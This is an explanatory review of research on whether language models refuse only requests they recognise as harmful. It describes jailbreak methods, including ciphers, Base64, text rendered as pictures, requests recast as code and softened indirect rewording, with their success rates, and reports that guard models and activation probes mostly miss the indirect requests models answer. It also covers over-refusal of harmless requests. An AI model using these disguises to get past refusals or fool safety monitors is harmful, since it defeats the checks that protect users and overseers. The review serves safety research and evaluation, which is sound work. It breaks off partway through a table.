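# Does a language model refuse only what it recognises as harmful? Recognition, refusal and ambiguous requests

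## What it means for a refusal to depend on recognition

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what text comes next from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models further to follow instructions, but also to refuse some of them. For example, a user who asks for help with poisoning a neighbour will normally get a short apology and no help. Similar training makes a model careful even when nobody has asked for anything forbidden, such as when a message hints at thoughts of suicide.

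A model needs some way to tell which requests to refuse. Recognition here means the model's judgment, internal or written, that a request or situation is harmful or sensitive. If refusal depends on recognition, a model will answer a harmful request it fails to recognise, as it would any other request. That would help explain jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request that get a model to answer it despite being trained to refuse.

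*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), includes an example of what this dependence might look like. It compares how o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, responded to two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material. Both versions ask for the same information, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other is slightly more open about wanting to light something from a distance. o3 answered the engineering version in full and refused the more open one. Its published reasoning described the engineering version as a request for technical calculations, while for the open version it mentioned dangerous instructions and a policy against them. This is one hand-picked pair, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

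### How developers train refusal

Before safety training, a model answers many requests it should refuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, through its published training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests a model should refuse, the raw model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the finished chat version and 7.6% for the finished reasoning version. Most of the drop came early. After the stage in which the model imitates example replies, the chat version was already at 3.0%, slightly below its final rate.

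*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each example reply into a refusal statement, which is a stock sentence declining the request, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. The rationale can be generic or can name the requested act and its harm. This difference matters for recognition because a stock sentence doesn't show which feature of the request called for refusal. The model has to infer that from the examples, and it may learn to refuse based on a feature that only tends to accompany harm.

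One result is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) gives the example of someone asking how to break into the car detailing business, which a model may mistake for a question about breaking into cars. Ai2 built a training set that includes harmless requests like this one, and training on them reduced over-refusal.

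After imitation training, developers usually train the model on preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that the second model scores its replies higher. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) combined comparisons about helpfulness with data from red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful replies out of the model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used no human labels for harmlessness. Instead, a model criticises and revises replies according to written principles, and model judgments supply the preferences. This method explicitly relies on a model's ability to recognise harm, and the paper reports that language models get much better at identifying harms as they become more capable.

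OpenAI took written rules further in deliberative alignment, its method for o1 and o3. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has a written specification. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification and writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then sees the prompt without the specification and learns to reproduce the reasoning, so that it can apply the rule without being shown it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the aim as an ability to identify relevant policies, which is a form of recognition, and to reason over them.

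All of these methods are limited because a person or a model must first choose the requests used to train refusal, and people choose what they can recognise as harmful. Training then rewards refusing those kinds of request, but does not penalise answering harmful requests of a kind that nobody thought to include. A model could therefore perform almost perfectly in training by refusing whatever resembles the training examples, and its performance would not show whether it had learned to respond to harm itself, to tone or to vocabulary.

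Yuan and colleagues make a related criticism of OpenAI's own earlier practice, which treated every prompt as either safe or unsafe. They argue that this works for openly malicious prompts but fails when the wording obscures the intent. It also suits dual-use requests badly, because their answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the reply's safety and one for its helpfulness. A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a fair amount. Given the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered safer help. The change moves the judgment from the asker's intent to the content of the answer, but the model still has to make one. In GPT-5's published reasoning, a possible use in explosive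 devices comes up before the decision to withhold anything.

### Where the idea comes from

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) presented an early form of the idea in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two reasons why jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models.

They called one of them "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attack can set these aims against each other. For instance, it may tell the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. This drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the developers' red-teaming, compared with 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting.

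The other cause, mismatched generalisation, bears more directly on recognition. A model's general training covers far more ground than its safety training, so it can understand some kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tried requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 was capable enough to read the encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of it, so it gave harmful answers to only 3%, with 91% of outcomes unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither cause, and that models would need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

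The percentages describe only those models, which are no longer in use, but the distinction has lasted. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could see only what the models wrote, so mismatched generalisation is a claim about gaps in training. It leaves open what happens inside a model that reads an encoded request and answers it. The model may not have registered the harm, or it may have registered it in a form that safety training had never linked to refusal.

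### Three accounts of a harmful answer

According to the *missed recognition* account, the model answers because it did not recognise the harm, and it would have refused if it had. The o3 example fits this account well, as far as written reasoning is a guide to what the model recognised.

In *recognition without action*, the model registers the harm but does not refuse. Competing objectives would produce this. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses "safety relay" for the proposed link through which a model's internal distinctions about harm influence whether it refuses. On this account, the relay fails. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put forward a stronger hypothesis, that recognition and refusal are tightly coupled in a model's early layers and become independent in the deeper ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models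 represent the two separately, so it is at least possible for a model to recognise harm without refusing.

*Cue reading* is the more unsettling account because it reinterprets the model's successes as well as its failures. On this account, the model responds only to alarming words or forms, never to harm itself. It refused correctly because harmful requests in training tended to be explicit, meaning that they stated their aim openly. When a harmful request is not explicit, nothing triggers a refusal.

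The accounts can all be true, for different inputs and even within one model. Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and they cite evidence that its developer had trained it against harmful role play. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play form, which looks like cue reading. But it gave harmful answers to 38% of the Base64 requests, and a failure to recognise the harm explains those answers at least as well as cue reading does.

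### What each account predicts

The simplest test is to reword a request without changing its intent and count how often the model refuses. Softer wording could reduce refusals under all three accounts, so a fall alone does not show which is right. If the model missed the harm, it should start refusing again once the harm is made plain, even in calm language. If it recognises the harm but does not act on it, it should answer the request even though it would call it harmful if asked. If it relies on cues in the wording, it should make errors in both directions, such as refusing a harmless question about how to kill a computer process and answering a harmful one phrased in bland words.

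A count of a model's refusals can include some that the model did not make. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the model's own written refusals from those of a classifier that screens the input and a filter that screens the output. Separate classifiers of this kind are called guard models. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the input classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

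Other tests use a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers record the activations for requests already labelled harmful or harmless, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn them into a harmfulness score. The harmful requests that the model answers should score low if the cause is missed recognition and high if it is recognition without action. Under cue reading, the score should rise and fall with vocabulary and phrasing, whatever the request is for.

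A probe may score highly because it has picked up the model's plan to refuse instead of a judgment about the request, since the two go together in ordinary data. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separate them using requests that one model refuses and another answers. Every pair among their 15 models disagreed on at least 115 requests. On these, a judgment of the request should be much the same in both models, while a plan should match each model's own reply. They also train simple text classifiers on the same examples, without access to the activations. A probe that does no better than these classifiers may be detecting only what can be inferred from the wording.

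A probe can also rely on cues when the model itself does not. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests containing alarming vocabulary. This finding is about the probes, and the model's refusals might still depend on something better than these cues.

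Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or remove one, while the model processes an unchanged text, and observe how its behaviour changes. The harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse, and removing it stops the model refusing. If a disguised request got through because the model missed the harm, adding the harmfulness direction should restore the refusal. If the model had already registered the harm, adding that direction should change little. If the model responds to cues such as blunt phrasing, a direction that represents only blunt phrasing, computed entirely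 from harmless text, should work about as well as the harmfulness direction. Adding the refusal direction produces refusals under any of these accounts, so it does little to distinguish them.

### A score and a threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses every request that scores above 2. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The model then refuses 84% of harmful requests and has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses, of 2.3%.

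AUROC, the usual summary of a detector, does not depend on where the threshold is set, unlike a false-positive rate. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(*d′*/√2), where *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. (The √2 is there because the difference between two such scores has √2 times the standard deviation of either score.) A *d′* of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98.

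Now suppose that attackers disguise the harmful requests.

| Case | Average harmful score | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Disguise lowers the score | 1.5 | 2 | 31% | 2.3% | 0.86 |
| Disguise raises the threshold | 3 | 3.5 | 31% | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| Lowered score, threshold cut to compensate | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 0.86 |

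When the disguise halves the average score, refusals fall from 84% to 31%, while AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.86. Harm can therefore still be read from the score even when the model refuses far fewer harmful requests. A researcher who saw only the AUROC might miss the weaker signal and conclude that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it. Pure recognition without action occurs when the disguise raises the threshold and leaves the score unchanged. The model refuses 31% of harmful requests under both disguises, so telling them apart requires either the score itself or the refusal rate on harmless requests in the same disguise.

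Lowering the threshold restores the lost refusals but also causes refusals of almost a third of harmless requests. Real detectors face the same trade-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Psychologists call the distance between the averages sensitivity and the placement of the threshold the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated both from the refusals of 13 models. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a *d′* of 3.02 and an AUROC of 0.984, close to the values for the invented model with plain wording. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, mainly moved the criterion.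 All 13 models refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, while the effects on sensitivity were much smaller and less consistent. Because they computed sensitivity from refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that it does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the same distinction to a model's decision about whether a situation calls for using a tool, and they moved the criterion by steering. Their results make it more plausible that a model's readiness to act can shift independently of its sensitivity, although their tasks did not involve refusing harmful requests.

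Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found something close to the lowered score for harmful requests. He had 647 harmful requests written in blunt, direct and indirect wording, and set a probe on Gemma-4-31B to flag 1% of ordinary requests. It flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 43% of the indirect ones, while AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.91. He also measured where requests fell along the model's harmfulness direction, in standard deviations of the harmless requests. At every level of bluntness, the requests that the model answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5, and those it refused averaged 3.1 or more. The cut-off for flagging 1% of harmless requests was 2.1. If the model had fully registered the harm and answered anyway, the two groups should have scored about the same. The gap favours missed recognition or cue reading for these requests, and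 the AUROC of 0.91 does not show it.

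## Tests with encoded and disguised requests

The Base64 test that Wei and colleagues ran on GPT-4 is one example of a test in which researchers keep the content of a harmful request but change its form. Researchers may also put the request into a cipher, write its characters as number codes, draw the text as a picture or rewrite it as unfinished computer code. They then count how often the model gives a harmful answer.

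A model can give a specific, relevant answer to a disguised request only if it has worked out what the request asks for. If it gives such an answer but refuses the same request in plain English, it can understand the request in more forms than it refuses.

The absence of a harmful answer is harder to interpret. The model may have decoded the request and recognised the harm, failed to decode it, or refused because it refuses everything in that form. Harmless requests in the same disguise help to separate these cases. If the model answers them sensibly, it can decode the disguise and does not refuse everything in that form, so its refusals of harmful requests must depend on their content, though possibly only on an alarming word.

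### CipherChat

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test called CipherChat. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 to converse in a cipher, explained how the cipher worked and gave three sample exchanges. They then sent 199 unsafe requests about crime. Human raters judged 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request.

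| Form of the request | Valid replies, GPT-3.5 | Valid replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-4, harmless sample exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55% | 40% |
| Caesar cipher (each letter shifted along the alphabet) | 0% | 94% | – | 73% | 26% |
| ASCII number codes | 48% | 100% | 37% | 68% | 2% |
| Ordinary English, described as a cipher | 100% | 96% | 38% | 71% | 1% |

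Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply to the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 avoided unsafe replies in Morse code and the Caesar cipher only because it could not use them. GPT-4 could use both, and more than half of its replies were unsafe.

Disguise explains only part of this, because the sample exchanges in the original prompt were unsafe. When harmless ones replaced them, GPT-4's unsafe replies to number codes almost disappeared, while Morse code and the Caesar cipher kept part of their effect. The version in ordinary English drew as many unsafe replies as the real ciphers, although it had nothing to decode. Those replies can't come from the model being better at reading a code than at refusing in it. They fit competing objectives better, since the prompt gave the model a role and examples that discouraged refusal.

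A model could also understand a disguised request without complying with it. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the requests in number codes, and none of its replies was unsafe.

### Ruling out confusion

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows the simplest use of a comprehension check, which is to exclude models that cannot read an encoding. None of its models could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, so the paper reports no results for it. The paper also excludes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from its Base64 test because that model could not read Base64. If Llama had been included, its failure to decode the prompts could have been mistaken for safety. The test kept two larger Qwen2.5 models, and about a fifth of their replies to 150 harmful prompts passed the paper's cut-off for harmfulness.

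Checking that a model can decode a disguised request doesn't show whether it refuses every request in that form, including harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven papers on disguised requests and finds only one that reported how often models refused harmless requests in the same disguise. It also runs this control on four small open models, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes.

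One of Zhang and colleagues' disguises replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and another uses mathematical bold letters. They put each disguised request inside a short template with a notice that the request is encoded. To measure the effect of the template alone, they also used it with unaltered requests. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

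| Model | Plain text | Plain text, announced as encoded | Lookalike letters | Bold letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 | 59 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 | 86 / 9 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 | 44 / 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 | 100 / 100 |

Llama looks the safest of the four models under lookalike letters only if harmless requests are ignored, because it refused those just as often. Most of the rise in its refusals of harmless requests came from the announcement, which raised them from 10% to 83% on plain text. This is a crude form of cue reading, because the cue is not part of the request. Mistral's perfect score under bold letters is even weaker evidence of safety, because the model could not read the letters.

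Qwen did much better. The announcement had little effect on it, and when requests were written in bold letters, it still refused most of the harmful ones and few of the harmless ones. It could therefore still detect whatever it was responding to in the disguised requests, whether that was harm or alarming vocabulary.

Tülu is the clearest case of a model that understood disguised requests but refused fewer of the harmful ones. It read the bold letters perfectly, but its refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 44%. Its sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the refusal rates in the table, is 2.7 in plain text, 1.5 with lookalike letters and 1.4 with bold ones. Both disguises therefore reduced its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests by about the same amount. However, lookalike letters lowered its threshold for refusing, while bold letters raised it. A test with only harmful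 requests would have shown a trivial effect for lookalike letters and a severe one for bold letters.

These refusal rates need careful interpretation because the model that judged the replies also counted irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the request as refusals. In a sample of its "refusals", one annotator put 63% in those two categories and another put 49%. For requests written in lookalike letters, however, leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests.

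Tülu's developer published the model at each stage of its training, so Zhang and colleagues could also test whether further training carries over to disguised text, and it did. Between the first and last stages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 in text written with lookalike letters. The disguise reduced the gap by about 35 points at both stages, so further training did not make up the difference. Still, safety training had some effect beyond ordinary writing, which a strict reading of mismatched generalisation would not suggest.

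### Text as pictures

*ArtPrompt* (2024) replaced the words most likely to cause a refusal with drawings of those words made from keyboard characters. Models often failed to read the drawings but could infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. This slightly complicates the logic of the tests, because a model can understand a request without decoding every part of it. Testing whether a model can read the drawing on its own may therefore underestimate what it understands in context.

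In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models that accept images, both as typed text and as pictures of the same text. The pictures did not draw more harmful answers from any of the models. They should have drawn more if refusal training covers typed text better than pictures. GPT-4o answered 36% of the typed prompts and at most 8% of the pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47% and at most 22%. The difference was smaller for Mistral-Large-3, which answered 85% of the typed prompts and 76% of the pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B answered just under half in either form.

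Legibility explains some of the variation. When the print was six pixels high, Claude answered only 1% of the pictures and Mistral 15%, and success levelled off once the print reached 10 to 12 pixels. But legibility can't explain why, on GPT-4o and Claude, large, clear print still worked less well than typed text.

Prompts shown as pictures may have succeeded less often on these two models for reasons other than better recognition of harm. The prompts already contained jailbreaks, some of which rely on exact strings of characters that a picture may disrupt. On GPT-4o, prompts with one type of machine-optimised string succeeded 76% of the time as text and 5% as pictures. The models may also be more likely to refuse any instructions in an image, and testing this would require harmless instructions in the same form.

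### Requests recast as code

Models learn from a great deal of computer code, but most of the examples that teach them to refuse are in ordinary language. *CodeAttack* (2024) exploited this by turning harmful requests into code for the model to complete. The method got past every model tested more than 80% of the time, and it worked better the less the disguised request resembled natural language.

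That disguise has since become much less effective. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) retested it and several others on eight later models.

| Disguise | GPT-4o | GPT-5 chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | 6% | 22% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| CodeAttack | 36% | 6% | 4% | 20% | 62% |
| CodeChameleon (encryption combined with code) | 94% | 94% | 70% | 98% | 48% |
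| CodeMimicry (up to five attempts) | 90% | 96% | 90% | 100% | 96% |

A disguise that fails on one model may work on almost every request to another, and a new variant can succeed where an older one has stopped working. The zero success rates for CipherChat are hard to interpret because Claude may have noticed the harm in the requests, while Llama may have been unable to read them.

Liang and colleagues propose a new method, CodeMimicry, which succeeded 76% of the time on the first attempt and 96% within five attempts across all eight models. They interpret this as a failure of safety training to extend to code, but their own tests on GPT-4o only partly support that explanation. The code succeeded 90% of the time with its full set of surrounding instructions, 36% with no instructions, and 32% when they removed only the wording that discouraged refusal. Much of the effect therefore came from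 ordinary sentences that set helpfulness against safety, although the bare code still had a substantial success rate. The code also described the harmful step in neutral technical terms, so the wording of the request changed along with its form.

### Are stronger models more exposed?

Stronger models can decode more disguised requests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions and compared the results with the models' normal scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The experiment measured how well models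 answer disguised questions, not whether they refuse them, but it does mean that developers can rely less and less on an attacker's disguise to make a model's answers worse.

It is less clear whether stronger models also give more harmful answers. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models invented encodings during the conversation and varied how many letters the encoding changed. In the smaller models, which they studied most closely, changing only a few letters led to refusals, and changing many led to nonsense. Harmful answers were most common in between, where the models could follow the encoding only with difficulty.

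One proposed explanation, "computational overload", is that decoding uses up capacity the model would otherwise spend on judging the request. If so, a given cipher should become less effective at avoiding refusal as models improve, while harder ciphers become usable. Mismatched generalisation alone does not obviously predict that models will refuse lightly scrambled requests, since that text is unusual too. Cue reading does predict these refusals, because light scrambling leaves many alarming words easy to recognise.

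Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main results only partly support this. With repeated attempts, the attack succeeded on 86% of one standard set of harmful requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 82% against the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. But it succeeded on 59% against GPT-4o, compared with 64% against the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Evidence also suggests that a model can notice harm in a text once it has decoded the text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked models to decode text without acting on it. Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o, a weaker decoder, exactly decoded 48% and 42%, respectively.

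Part of Claude's drop could come from differences between the two sets of texts. With the Caesar cipher, though, its exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and a looser measure of overlapping words fell almost as far, from 1.00 to 0.65. If Claude had only made more spelling mistakes, the looser score should have stayed high, as GPT-4o's did. Claude, the better decoder of the two, seems to have declined about a third of the harmful texts outright. To do that, it must have registered something about their content, which GPT-4o showed less sign of doing.

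A model may decode a harmful request without noticing the harm, depending on how it does the decoding. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that recent models can follow ciphers that made older ones produce gibberish. With written reasoning switched on, however, they first translate the request into English, and their safety training then holds. More capable models can therefore understand more kinds of disguised request, but capability alone does not determine how they respond.

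### What an answer leaves open

Tülu answered more than half of the harmful requests written in bold letters, but its answers do not show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. The comprehension control shows that the model understood what the request asked for, but not whether it judged the request harmful.

If removing the pressure against refusal from the surrounding prompt restores refusals, as it often did for GPT-4o with CodeMimicry, the model was probably able to recognise the harm all along. But the same change could have altered how it read the request. Looking inside a model can reveal more. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that CodeAttack weakened Llama-3.1-8B's signals for both harmfulness and refusal before the reply began, and that a fainter harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing. A model can therefore miss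 the harm in a request at first, then recognise it partway through a harmful answer and still continue.

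## Tests that change the wording and keep the intent

When a request is written in a cipher or shown in a picture, testers can't be sure the model could read it. Rewording the request in ordinary English removes that doubt. If a model refuses one wording and answers another that asks for the same thing, the wording caused the difference.

In earlier studies, models complied with harmful requests more often after rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put requests into the past tense, turning a question about how to do something into one about how people used to do it. Zeng and colleagues (2024) rewrote requests as persuasive appeals. Karne points out that these studies tested only the model that answers. He also tests the guard models and probes that should catch what that model lets through, and checks that the rewording did not change what was being requested.

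### One request in three wordings

Karne took his 647 harmful requests from the public test sets Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request had three versions that differed in explicitness. The indirect version only implies the aim and may use a hypothetical, a third party or a pretext. The direct version states the aim plainly in neutral words, and the blunt version states it without any softening. The original wording served as one of the three, usually the blunt or the direct one, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the others.

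Two judge models rated how explicit each version was from 1 to 10 and checked that it still made the same request. Karne accepted a set of three versions only if both judges confirmed that the intent was unchanged and their average score rose by at least two points from each version to the next. For 242 of the requests, this took more than one attempt.

Two human annotators then looked at 100 of the sets without knowing which version was which. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They were much worse at telling direct from blunt, and put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, when guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore better supported than the contrast between direct and blunt.

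Karne sent each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times, with written reasoning switched off, and a judge model labelled the replies. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. This is a demanding standard for the model, because a request that draws a harmful reply one time in ten has a 57% chance of counting as answered. The rule makes sense for safety, since a real user can ask again, but it counts more requests as answered than a test with one reply per request would.

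| Wording | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 (53%) | 482 (74%) |
| Direct | 71 (11%) | 114 (18%) |
| Blunt | 12 (2%) | 27 (4%) |

Gemma answered only 60 of the requests, or 9%, in their original wording. Anyone who tested it only on the published sets would have had little warning of how it responds to indirect versions of the same requests.

Gemma refused 344 requests on all eight attempts when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 284 of these, direct wording was not enough, and Gemma answered only the indirect version. The pattern holds in each of the three test sets and across types of harm. The share of indirect requests that Gemma answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other non-violent crime.

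### Is an indirect request a milder one?

One objection is that someone who asks indirectly is asking for less. If so, Gemma may have given a harmless general answer to a harmless general question, and the experiment does not show that it did anything wrong.

Karne tested this by grading each answer against the original request rather than the softened wording that produced it. Mild answers to mild questions should do badly on this test, because they would not contain what the original request asked for. But Gemma gave indirect askers the help it withheld from blunt ones. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two human annotators also compared answers with the original requests and judged whether each answer gave the user what they had asked for in a usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they labelled, and the other for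 194 of 200.

That answers the objection about content, but a related objection concerns the person asking. An indirect version can include a story or an innocent excuse, while in a blunt one the asker can say that the act is illegal or that they hope to get away with it. These details are evidence about who is asking and why, so a model that takes them into account is doing more than reacting to tone.

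The direct versions contain neither an excuse nor a declaration of bad intent. Gemma answered 71 of them and 340 of the indirect ones, so declared bad intent can't explain most of the gap. Excuses might still explain part of it. Separating their effect from that of indirectness would require indirect versions without an excuse, or direct versions with one.

An innocent excuse has some relevance if the aim of refusal is to judge the asker, but it matters much less if the aim is to keep dangerous information from people who might use it, since the answer is just as usable either way. OpenAI based the reward it adopted for GPT-5 on the second aim.

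### Guard models and probes miss the same requests

Karne ran four guard models on every version of every request, along with three detectors that read Gemma's activations. Of these detectors, the linear probe reads the last token of the request, the attention probe learns which tokens to give weight to, and Latent Guard compares the request's activations with average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each detector to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

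The ratio in the table compares how often each detector flagged the indirect requests that Gemma refused with how often it flagged those that Gemma answered. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that Gemma answered and the detector did not flag.

| Detector | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Indirect and refused by Gemma: flagged | Indirect and answered by Gemma: flagged | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
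|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

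Every detector does worst on the requests where it is most needed. Most of a guard's score on a harmful test set comes from flagging requests that the model would have refused anyway, which adds nothing. Llama Guard 3 scores fairly well on blunt requests but lets through more than nine in ten of the 344. Of the seven detectors, gpt-oss-safeguard is the least uneven. It reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict, but it still missed 153 of the 344, and its ratio rose to 2.0 on direct wording.

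The ratios could mostly reflect severity rather than wording, if Gemma answers the less serious requests and the guards flag the more serious ones. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guards, the ratio was above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Requests in one category can still differ in severity, so this weakens that explanation without ruling it out. The fall from blunt to indirect wording is better evidence that wording matters, because it compares the same 647 requests in different wordings.

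Neither of the simple remedies worked well. When Karne let the text guards flag 10% of ordinary messages, which is far too many for most products, they still passed more than a third of the 344 requests. Karne also tested pairs of detectors that flagged a request if either member did. With each pair's false-positive rate held at 1%, none beat the best single detector. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Fine-tuning a guard on all three wordings helped far more, but it caused some additional false alarms.

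### The harm reading follows the wording

The requests that Gemma answers score low on its harmfulness direction, but that result compares different requests. The three wordings allow a comparison between versions of the same request. For the 344 requests, the harmfulness score fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softest version that Gemma answered. For the 284 that Gemma answered only when they were indirect, it fell by 2.4 between the direct and indirect versions. The score on the refusal direction fell further, by 5.7 and 5.0 respectively.

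The fall in the harm reading again counts against the idea that Gemma recognises the harm in requests reworded this way but doesn't refuse them. Gemma may not have recognised the harm in the softer wording, or the "harm" reading may have been measuring bluntness instead.

Karne tried to separate these by steering, though in Qwen3Guard rather than in Gemma itself. He calculated the average change in the guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. From the other half, he took indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added this change to their activations in the guard, without changing the text. A full step is the average distance that a request's activations move between its indirect and blunt versions.

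| Direction added to the guard's activations | Flagged after half a step | Flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Random direction of the same size | 28% | 26% |
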